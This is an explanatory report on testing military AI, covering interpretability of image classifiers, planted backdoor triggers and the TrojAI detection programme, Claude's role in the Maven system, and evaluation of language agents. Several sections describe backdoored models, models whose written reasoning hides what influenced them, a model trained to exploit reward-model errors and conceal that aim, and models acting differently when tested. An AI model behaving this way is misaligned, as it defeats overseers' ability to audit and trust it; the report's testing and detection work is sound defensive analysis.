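Other methods start from the neurons and identify what each one responds to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method. SemanticLens finds the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. A vision-language model turns these crops into embeddings, and the software averages the embeddings for each neuron, using about 30 crops per neuron. A tester can then search the neurons by typing a word, much as one searches a photo library. The software also calculates how much each neuron contributes to each answer,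 since a model may have learned a concept without using it for the category in question.

The researchers applied SemanticLens to a widely used network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network relied partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people to identify oxen, because many of the ox photographs in its training data showed farmers working with the animals. To test this, the researchers generated pictures with these features but no ox. When a picture had only one of the features, its "ox" score was easy to distinguish from those of real ox photographs. When a picture had all three, "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers more than half the time.

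They also checked 26 other categories, and in every one the network used some background or irrelevant feature, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These results show how common shortcuts are, but not how many errors they cause.

A model for detecting skin cancer had more worrying faults. It treated red skin and blue plasters as signs that a mark was not melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence that it was. Dreyer and colleagues tried to repair it by switching off the 40 neurons, out of 512 in one layer, that they had linked to such features. This barely helped, and adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on the non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. They got much better results by removing the affected pictures, adding plasters, rulers and red tints to others at random, and retraining the model. A team that finds a "desert" neuron in the drone's classifier therefore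 shouldn't assume that switching it off will remove the shortcut.

SemanticLens can also reveal gaps in what a model has learned. The ImageNet network, for example, had no neuron that matched Angus or Hereford cattle. If a search of the drone's classifier finds nothing for "camouflage net", the team has a good reason to test the classifier on vehicles under nets.

Unlike TCAV, SemanticLens lists important neurons that match none of the tester's concepts. Inspecting these neurons makes an unexpected shortcut easier to find, but a person still has to recognise what the crops have in common. This is difficult when one neuron responds to several unrelated things, which the researchers found was more common in some types of network than others. The names also depend on the vision-language model, and for the skin pictures the researchers used one trained on skin lesions. A military team may need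 a specialised model too, since TNO's error-grouping method, which also relied on a vision-language model, worked less well on military vehicles than on dogs.

### Why a purchased model may carry a trigger

A planted trigger is a deliberate shortcut. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives an example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A model distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but labels anyone wearing a certain military patch a civilian. An enemy who knew the trigger could use it to hide soldiers from the model.

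The company selling the model may not know that it contains a planted trigger. Developers routinely build on public data and models trained by others, and no single organisation can check all of this material. An employee with access to the model could also tamper with it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a planted trigger because whoever plants it will choose something rare. If no test picture contains the patch, the model will behave normally throughout the test. Keeping the test set secret from the developer doesn't help unless the set includes the trigger. The overall score may not reveal the problem either. In a benchmark described below, a network carrying 12 triggers was only 2.9 percentage points less accurate on normal pictures than it was before they were planted, and a buyer who never saw the original network would have no reason to be suspicious.

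### Two ways to search for a trigger

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model on any pictures. Software takes a large set of similar models, some clean and some with triggers, and calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of the weights. It then uses these statistics to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. This is fast, but a military program with a one-off design may not have enough similar models for comparison. If the company started from a public model, the team can subtract the original weights and check the difference for unusual patterns, which makes triggers much easier to detect.

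The other approach, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger itself. For each category, software looks for a small change that makes the model assign pictures of other things to that category. If the change has to cover about 10% of a picture to make the model label other objects "launcher" or "car", but only 0.5% to make it label them "truck", that suggests a trigger for "truck". The search also produces an image of the suspected trigger, which the team can add to new pictures to see whether the model's answer changes.

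Trigger inversion can raise false alarms, because clean models have weaknesses too. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may label a patch of grass as a cow. These findings are still useful to a safety tester. If a small patch of sand makes the drone's classifier label a truck as a launcher, the developer needs to fix that weakness whether or not anyone planted it.

### The TrojAI programme

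IARPA's TrojAI programme was the largest test of these methods. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. From 2020, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, malware detectors and programs that navigate simulated worlds.

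In each round, research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors. The US standards agency, NIST, then ran the detectors on models that the teams had never seen. The main measure became AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random model with a trigger a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. One team's weight analysis got these results in seven consecutive rounds:

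| Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |
| Simulated navigation I | 0.99 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Simulated navigation II | 0.95 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 |

The method did much worse on object detectors, the models closest to what a drone might use, than on most other types. It generally does worse as models grow, because a trigger can then consist of many tiny changes spread over many weights. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially for larger models, though it takes far more computing.

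About half of the models in the trials had triggers, but the share among purchased models is probably much lower. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 have one. A detector with an AUC of 0.75 might flag 68% of the models with triggers and 32% of the clean ones, which would mean about 7 correct alarms and 317 false ones. Of the 676 or so models it passed, about 3 would have a trigger, so a clean scan would only reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.5%. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 might raise 50 false alarms for every 10 correct ones. A team should therefore investigate flagged models further and never take a clean scan as proof that a model has no trigger.

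Detectors also worked less well on unfamiliar models. A technique that worked on images often failed on language and took a lot of work to adapt. Even within one type of model, detectors tended to fit the peculiarities of their training examples. Many worked well with a new network design or a new source of training pictures, but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the model had trained and what the trigger looked like. As with explanation methods, the team should first try a detector on clean and faulty copies of the drone's classifier.

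Less reliable triggers could also be harder to find. In one round on language models, detectors did almost as well on triggers that often failed as on those that usually worked. In a later round with larger language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was close to guessing.

Finding a trigger doesn't mean that the developer can remove it. The programme scored repairs by multiplying two figures:

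fidelity = share of the trigger's success rate removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 80% of the trigger's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because some of the unwanted behaviour may survive.

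Tests with the programme's detectors found no coordinated attacks among models from public collections. That is somewhat reassuring, but the detectors could have missed some. The report recommends that organisations set up a specialist team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. It also recommends checking where data and models came from, filtering inputs and monitoring models in use, since no single safeguard is enough.

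### Whether people can recognise a trigger

Trigger inversion often produces a strange, blurry image. If testers can't tell what it shows, they will struggle to decide what to look for in the field. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues measured how well people could identify triggers from such images. They used a network with 12 triggers of three kinds. Some were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Some were ordinary objects, such as a fork, and some were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur.

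The researchers compared nine tools that generate images of possible triggers. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each used a different tool, and the tenth used all nine together. Each person chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for triggers that were visual styles. Using all nine together gave the best result, though the difference could have been due to chance.

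Heat maps did badly even with the advantage of images that already contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on such images and checked whether the maps highlighted the trigger patch. Most of the methods struggled to beat simple edge-tracing software. Real faults may be harder to find than these triggers, since models usually learn planted triggers very strongly and testers looking for real faults don't get a list of eight options to choose from.

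The researchers then held a competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe. The best earlier result was 49%, and the winning entry set a new record. The runner-up, FEUD, reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and redraws it with an image generator. Reese and colleagues give FEUD's results for each trigger, which average out as follows:

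| Kind of trigger | People who identified it |
|---|---|
| Patch | 59% |
| Ordinary object | 63% |
| Visual style | 13% |

The average over all 12 triggers was 45%, and the result for styles was no better than guessing. This weakness matters for military images because haze, a colour cast or a particular sensor's look affects the whole picture, much as a style does.

The competition also included four secret triggers, which entrants had to name without a list of options. Two of the five entries, the winner and *TextCAVs*, found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The automated version of TextCAVs compares the suspect network with a clean one and lists the words that affect only the suspect network's answers. The drone team could do the same if the contract provides the model the company started from, but the comparison could miss a trigger already in that model.

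## Language models and agents in planning and targeting

Armed forces also use AI that works with text. A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans. An agent is a language model connected to memory and to tools such as databases, so it can choose and carry out the steps of a task itself. As with the drone's classifier, testers need to know what these systems' outputs depend on, but most of the methods described so far need changes before they work on text.

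### Claude and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System puts data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Image models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can then compare available weapons, order a strike and watch the result. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

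At that time, the system's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) confirms that US forces were using Anthropic's products in the Iran operations. It cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said in March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from them.

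Accounts differ on what Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven as a whole identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Claude's share of that work remains unclear. If the language model only reports what other models found, the main risk for a team to test is a wrong or incomplete report. If it ranks targets, the team also has to test the ranking.

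The Pentagon has since changed suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names the first seven as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic is missing because it had insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the limits and declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court.

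Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had been moved off Claude by September, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also compared how Maven's users liked ChatGPT and Grok, two of the replacements. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a reprint of a BBC report.

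### What is known about the testing

Very little is public about how the Pentagon tested Claude before using it in Maven, or how it tested the replacements. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were under way. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The accuracy figures given earlier for Maven cover only object recognition in images, not its language models.

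Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier to eight without adding the staff and facilities to evaluate them. They favor more spending on evaluation and may not know about classified work. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the announcement commits the department to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

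Explaining a model may not reveal that its data is outdated, an error that appears to have contributed to a US strike in Iran. On 28 February, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, which fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The findings don't establish that a language model played any part. If a model had recommended the target because the agency's database listed it, a faithful explanation would have identified the database as the source but might not have revealed that the listing was out of date.

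### Why the earlier methods transfer badly

Most of the earlier methods explain a single score, but a planning assistant might produce 600 words, with no obvious number to explain. Testers can use the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

log probability of the answer = sum over its words of log(probability of the word, given the input and the words before it)

They can then delete one paragraph of the input at a time and see which deletion lowers this figure most. But the same recommendation can be worded in many ways. If deleting a paragraph makes "move east" less likely and "go to the eastern valley" more likely, the figure falls even though the advice has not changed. The supplier may also withhold the probabilities.

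A second obstacle is the number of tasks a language model performs. The drone's classifier only labels vehicles, so testers can list the conditions that matter. A language model in Maven may summarise documents, search for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, and its reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invented answers up to 94% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a team would still need separate results for each task.

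Models also change too quickly for slow testing to keep up. Michael said that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week", and the Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release. When Maven's users moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, any explanations of Claude's answers were no longer evidence about the system in use. A team that offers users three models must run its tests on each one.

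A supplier may keep the model's weights, in which case testers can only send text and read the replies. They can't compute gradients, test for concepts inside the model or analyse the weights for planted triggers. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes that readiness reviews check the contract, so that the military isn't left with a model it can't inspect or update. The framework is mainly for narrower AI, but this advice matters even more for language models, which few armed forces could build themselves. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing doesn't address the problem because it excludes generative AI.

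Metamorphic testing survives these obstacles best, because it needs only the model's answers.

### The model's stated reasoning

Language models can also give explanations in words. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can ask any model to explain its answer afterwards. These explanations are easy to obtain, and an analyst can read them without special training. But a model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may leave out things that influenced the answer.

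In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, so an analyst who relied on its reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in about three cases out of four. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, mentioned it 39% of the time.

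In another part of the study, the researchers trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old, and a hint in a quiz is simpler than a file of intelligence reports. Written reasoning may also be more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without working through the steps. A military team should therefore measure the rate for its own model and task. To test a planning assistant, the team could add the sentence "the commander prefers the eastern route" to the input, find the cases where this changes the recommendation, and count how many explanations in those cases mention the commander.

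Some teams use a second language model as a judge to review what an agent did, and the agent's stated reasoning can mislead this judge too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The team should therefore give the judge the log of the agent's actions, and also test whether its verdicts change when the agent's reasoning is removed.

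### Features inside a language model

A team with access to a model's activations can look for influences that the model's text leaves out. As in image models, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these. It rewrites the activations in one layer as a combination of a few items from a long list of "features":

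strength of feature i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction = c + sum over all features of (strength of feature i × direction of feature i)

Here x is the list of activations, and training sets the other numbers to minimise

(distance between x and its reconstruction)² + λ × sum of all feature strengths

The first part keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active for any given word. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

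Testers then collect the passages that activate each feature most and use them to name it, for example "requests from a superior". They can also turn a feature up or down to see whether the model's answer changes. This check is important because the name is only an interpretation. The reconstruction also loses some information, so a feature the tester needs may be missing from the list.

Anthropic tried this method, among others, in a blind audit described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group of researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four other teams, who didn't know the aim, then investigated the model.

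The three teams with the model's weights and training data all found its hidden aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations meant to draw the aim out. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, as an ordinary customer can, did not find it.

The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show how much sparse autoencoders contributed. The auditors were also specialists who knew there was something to find. But the result is directly relevant to military contracts, because a test team that can reach a supplier's model only over a network has roughly the same access as the fourth team.

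A team in that position depends more on the supplier's own examination. Laboratories publish some of their results in system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks and sometimes cover its internal features as well as its behaviour. These cards help a team decide what to test, but the laboratories' own tests can go wrong. Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026, in incidents involving cyber capabilities. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. A supplier's examination of a general-purpose model also can't show how it will behave inside Maven, with military data and other models around it.

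### How agents weaken the assumptions of ordinary testing

Richard and colleagues examined what happens to military testing when the system is an agent used for command and control, the work of directing forces. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices they drew eight assumptions about the system under test, and they conclude that agents weaken all eight:

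| Ordinary testing assumes that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar orders to move a unit may have very different consequences |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | It can gain new tools and further agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Variation in an early step changes every later step |
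| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays the same | It may reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text, and sound partial plans may conflict |
| An operator can understand and stop the system | It may produce recommendations faster than people can review them |

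The first row comes from an invented scenario in which an agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit. The agent also proposes to move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A standard test design would class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and might try only the harmless one.

The fifth row is a particular problem for explanations. Suppose an agent maintains a map of ships that each new watch officer inherits. The agent's memory holds both sensor reports and its own inferences from them, perhaps without distinguishing the two. After a month, an old guess may influence the agent's advice as much as an observation. The software version hasn't changed since the test, so the usual rules wouldn't prompt a new test.

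Small errors can also add up. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting them all right. That figure holds only if the steps are independent, which they usually aren't. One wrong step may make the next one more likely to fail, or the agent may notice and recover. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks many times, because they can't work out the success rate of a whole task from tests of single steps.

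The researchers inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running experiments on a military system. They used public sources, so classified programmes may already have solutions. Still, several of the problems follow almost directly from what an agent is. For instance, if an agent can choose its sources, testers cannot list all its inputs beforehand.

### The evidence that Richard and colleagues propose

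The researchers propose replacing a broad claim, such as "the planning agent is reliable", with ten narrower claims that tests could support. These cover seven of the eight assumptions. The exception is the operator's ability to supervise the agent, which would need separate studies with people.

Several claims concern limits on what the agent may do. The team declares the agent's role and operating conditions, much as makers of self-driving cars declare the roads and weather their cars can handle. For example, it might approve an agent to suggest search routes for drones in one region but not to allocate weapons. Software then checks each important action against written rules and blocks any that break them. The declared conditions can't cover everything, because war is harder to describe in advance than road traffic, and an enemy will look for the gaps.

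Testers also have to judge how the agent reached its answer, because a good plan may follow from a failed search and a lucky guess. A log of every source, tool and message lets testers check for wrong tools, steps in the wrong order and irreversible actions.

To find out whether an agent has changed, the team first needs to measure how much its behavior normally varies by running the same task repeatedly with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Later, the team can compare the agent in use with a frozen copy of the approved version. If they differ by more than this normal variation, the team can look for the cause by replaying a recorded run or altering one item in the agent's memory. The team must then be able to correct a false item everywhere it appears, including in summaries and in other agents' memories.

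Agents that work in teams need to be tested together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testers can also plant a known error in one agent's message and track which agents pass it on.

Some of this evidence can come only from use in the field. The researchers therefore want each test result to have an expiry condition and a named person responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They acknowledge that many of the methods are new and that nobody has validated them for command and control. But a team can already do the repeated runs, the logging and the controlled changes, and these are enough to test whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones.

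### Testing whether a cited report mattered

Suppose the Army adds a planning assistant to the reconnaissance drone. The assistant reads 12 reports and recommends that the drone search the eastern valley for launchers. It cites report 4, in which a patrol describes launcher tracks there. An analyst would find this convincing, but the tester wants to know whether report 4 affected the recommendation.

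The tester makes several versions of the file. One leaves out report 4. Another keeps it but moves the tracks to the western valley, with the same length, format and style. A third leaves out an unrelated report on fuel, to show how much the answer changes when any document disappears. The tester has also noticed a message in the file saying that the commander expects to find the launchers in the east, so a fourth version leaves that out. The assistant's answers vary from run to run, so the tester runs each version 50 times and clears the assistant's memory every time. The results might be:

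| Version of the file | Runs that recommend the eastern valley |
|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 50 |
| Fuel report removed | 44 of 50 |
| Report 4 removed | 41 of 50 |
| Report 4 places the tracks in the west | 40 of 50 |
| Commander's message removed | 18 of 50 |

Removing report 4 lowers the share from 90% to 82%, which is about 1.2 standard errors of the difference and could easily be chance. Moving the tracks to the other valley has only slightly more effect. Removing the commander's message lowers the share to 36%, a drop of nearly seven standard errors. The assistant was mostly repeating the commander's expectation and citing a report that happened to agree with it. If only 5 of the 45 original answers mention the message, the assistant's stated reasons are also a poor guide to what influenced it.

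The tester should rule out another explanation before reporting this result. If reports 7 and 9 also describe tracks in the east, removing report 4 alone would change the recommendation little, even if the sightings strongly influenced it. The tester should therefore also change all three reports together. If only one report changes, the assistant may flag the conflict to the user, which is good behaviour that the tester should record separately from an unchanged recommendation.

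An agent that searches for its own reports is harder to test, because it may find the same information elsewhere after the tester removes report 4. The tester can record one run and replay its search results, changing only report 4. This isolates the report's effect, but the recording has no results for any new search the agent tries. The tester should therefore repeat the test with live searches in a copy of the database, and use the log to see where the agent looked instead.

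The same procedure can test for the kind of error behind the Minab strike. The tester starts with a file in which an old record lists a building as part of a military base, then adds a newer record that describes it as a school. The assistant should stop recommending the building as a target, or at least point out the conflict. If it still recommends the building without comment in 12 of 50 runs, the tester has found a failure point in how the assistant handles newer records that contradict older ones.

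Even 300 clean runs on one file put no limit on the failure rate for others, so the team should use many different files, in which the newer record is sometimes in another format, in another language or near the end of a long document. It should also include files in which the newer record is wrong, because an assistant that always relies on the newest record would pass the first test but be easy for an enemy to deceive.

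## Deciding what to do with a failure point

Once a team confirms a failure point, someone has to decide whether the force can use the system anyway. Testers rarely make that decision, but they rate the failure and lay out the choices for the program manager and the commanders who will use the system.

### Rating the failure

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by Pentagon and outside researchers, proposes a way to make such decisions. It uses a military safety standard's definition of risk, which combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A mishap is an event that harms people, property, the environment or the mission.

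For a failure point, it helps to break the probability into parts that a team can measure separately:

unnoticed errors = number of pictures × share with the condition × error rate × (1 − chance that the operator notices)

Severity depends on what happens after the error. If the drone mistakes a truck for a launcher, the error wastes a flight when an analyst sends another drone to look, but it could get the driver killed when the label goes straight to a missile crew. The team should rate severity before frequency, because a low frequency can make a disastrous failure look acceptable. For the worst outcomes, it makes sense to set a limit on unnoticed errors, however rare the conditions that produce them.

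A team should take the share of pictures with the condition from the mission plan, not the test set. That share can change quickly, because an enemy who learns that the drone fails in smoke will make more smoke. The team should therefore repeat its calculation with a much higher share than the planners expect.

To estimate the chance that an operator notices a wrong label, the team has to run a trial in which analysts see some labels that the team knows are wrong. Smoke that confuses the model probably obscures the vehicle for the analyst too. Kapusta and colleagues suggest that explainability can control some risks by helping users avoid mishaps. But explanations can also make people accept wrong answers, so the trial should compare analysts who see heat maps with analysts who don't.

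### Four choices

Retraining is the only option that can remove the cause of a failure. It suits failures that are common in the mission and that the developer can illustrate with new pictures. But it takes time and may fix only part of the problem, as removing the background did in the radar case.

Restricting the system's use is faster and leaves the model unchanged, so the earlier test results still apply. The force might use the drone's labels only in clear air and have analysts label the smoky pictures themselves. This works if someone can recognise the condition in time and commanders respect the limit under pressure. It works less well when the model relies on a shortcut such as desert ground, because the restriction would have to cover every kind of ground on which the model is unreliable.

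A warning keeps the label but prompts the analyst to check it. It takes little effort to add and suits failures that a person can correct once alerted. But if most warnings are false, analysts will learn to ignore them.

Refusing to field the system makes sense when an error could be disastrous, the operator is unlikely to catch it, and nobody can predict when it will happen. But refusal leaves the force working without the system, so the fair comparison is between the system and what analysts can do now, not between the system and a perfect detector.

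### A detector that fails in smoke

Suppose the drone's detector processes 1,000 pictures a month. It is wrong about 40% of pictures with smoke and 1% of pictures without smoke. Analysts notice 80% of its errors on pictures without smoke, but only 30% of its errors on pictures with smoke.

Retraining would cut the error rate in smoke to 10% but raise it to 2% in clear air. Alternatively, the team could add software that recognises smoke and sends those pictures to an analyst. The software catches 90% of smoky pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clear ones. If the analysts label every flagged picture correctly, which is optimistic, the monthly results are:

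| Choice | Errors, smoke in 2% | Unnoticed | Errors, smoke in 30% | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field it unchanged | 18 | 8 | 127 | 85 |
| Retrain | 22 | 5 | 44 | 24 |
| Send smoky pictures to an analyst | 10 | 2 | 19 | 10 |

When 2% of pictures have smoke, retraining increases the total number of errors, because accuracy falls slightly on the 980 clear pictures in every 1,000 and rises sharply on only the 20 with smoke. Retraining reduces the total only when more than about 3% of pictures have smoke. A team that counted all errors equally would therefore reject retraining at 2%, even though it makes the drone safer by reducing unnoticed errors. Analysts catch most of the extra errors in clear air.

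At 2%, restriction is the best choice because the analysts have to label only 67 pictures a month, which takes under three and a half hours at three minutes each. At 30%, they have to label 305, so they are doing nearly a third of the job the Army bought the detector to do. The Army then has good reason to pay for retraining and use the restriction in the meantime.

Replacing the restriction with a warning would work poorly at 2%, because only about one warning in nine would concern a wrong label, compared with more than one in three at 30%.

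If the labels went directly to a weapon, with no analyst to catch errors, even the 2% mission would have 18 errors a month. The team should then recommend against fielding the detector, whatever its overall accuracy.

### Why retraining restarts the checks

The retrained model may do worse than the old one on pictures the old one handled well. In this example, its error rate in clear air doubled, which a test using only smoky pictures would miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the team would need roughly 2,300 pictures taken in clear air for each version if it tested the two versions on separate sets.

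The new training pictures can also introduce another shortcut. If the developer photographed launchers in smoke at one exercise and had few smoky pictures without launchers, the model could learn to treat smoke as evidence of a launcher. The team therefore has to count the labels against the metadata again, make new heat maps, and repeat the masking and scene-change tests. It also needs fresh smoky pictures for these tests, because the developer may have trained on the ones that revealed the fault.

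Kapusta and colleagues similarly want developers to check that they made an improvement and that it solved the problem. Kapusta and colleagues also treat retraining as a modification that someone has to review and approve.

### The assurance argument

An assurance argument, which Kapusta and colleagues call an assurance case, is a structured argument that a claim about a system is true, with the evidence for it. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what its users intend without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The developer breaks this into narrower claims that evidence can support. For the drone in the 2% mission, these might include:

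| Claim | Main evidence | What explanations add |
|---|---|---|
| The detector errs on no more than 2% of clear pictures | Results on the independent test set | Nothing, because a heat map can't measure an error rate |
| Smoke itself causes the errors | The same vehicles with and without smoke | A suspected cause to test, such as heat moving from the vehicle to the smoke |
| The detector doesn't rely on desert ground | The same launchers on other ground | A reason to choose this test, and a check on whether the reliance returns after retraining |
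| Analysts receive at least 90% of smoky pictures | Flight tests of the smoke software | Very little |
| No other serious failure point remains | Tests of every listed condition, and error groups | More places to look, but never proof that none remains |

An explanation is most useful in this argument when it connects a failure to its cause. Suppose the detector makes fewer errors in smoke after retraining. If the heat maps also highlight the vehicles again, and the detector still works when the team changes the ground, the team has more reason to expect the improvement to last. Without those checks, the lower error rate might come from a new shortcut, and the heat maps alone would be weak evidence against that.

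Writing the argument down also shows gaps between separate reviews. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a safety board confirms that a robot is mechanically reliable, and a security team checks it for familiar software weaknesses. Both find the robot acceptable, but neither checks whether a deceptive pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

The framework has no fixed limit for acceptable risk and leaves developers to set the criteria and procedures others use to accept the argument. It defines a system as "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it. People can be confident and wrong, so someone outside the program should try to find fault with the argument before anyone accepts it.

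### Monitoring after fielding

Approval rests on assumptions that can stop being true. Kapusta and colleagues want users to monitor the model's performance, the conditions it operates in, signs that its inputs are changing, and mishaps. They also want reviews of operators' complaints, control over which version each unit runs, and a new assessment at regular intervals and after major changes.

Errors in the field are difficult to measure because nobody knows the right answer for most pictures, but changes in conditions are easier to measure. If the Army approved the drone for a mission with smoke in 2% of pictures, analysts could count the flagged pictures that really show smoke. With 250 pictures a week, they should expect four or five. A sensible rule might be to review the approval if they count ten or more in a week. The count would reach ten in fewer than 2% of weeks if the share of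 smoky pictures stayed at 2%, and in about 87% of weeks if it rose to 6%. These figures assume that smoky pictures arrive independently, but one battle can produce dozens, so the rule would raise more false alarms in practice.

Counting pictures with smoke can't reveal unknown failure points. To find those, analysts could label 50 random pictures a week without seeing the detector's answers, and the team could then examine the pictures where the analysts and the detector disagree. The approval should also name who can suspend the detector's use, since otherwise an alarm may lead only to another report.

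This planning doesn't always happen. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

### Fewer people to check the decision

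In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, Military Times reports. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the test office's budget was cut by almost 80%.

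The office has since regained some posts, going from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table doesn't seem to cover every post that Hegseth cut, since its figures for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126. The group for land warfare, which would presumably oversee an Army drone, fell from 19 posts to 4 and then rose to 5.

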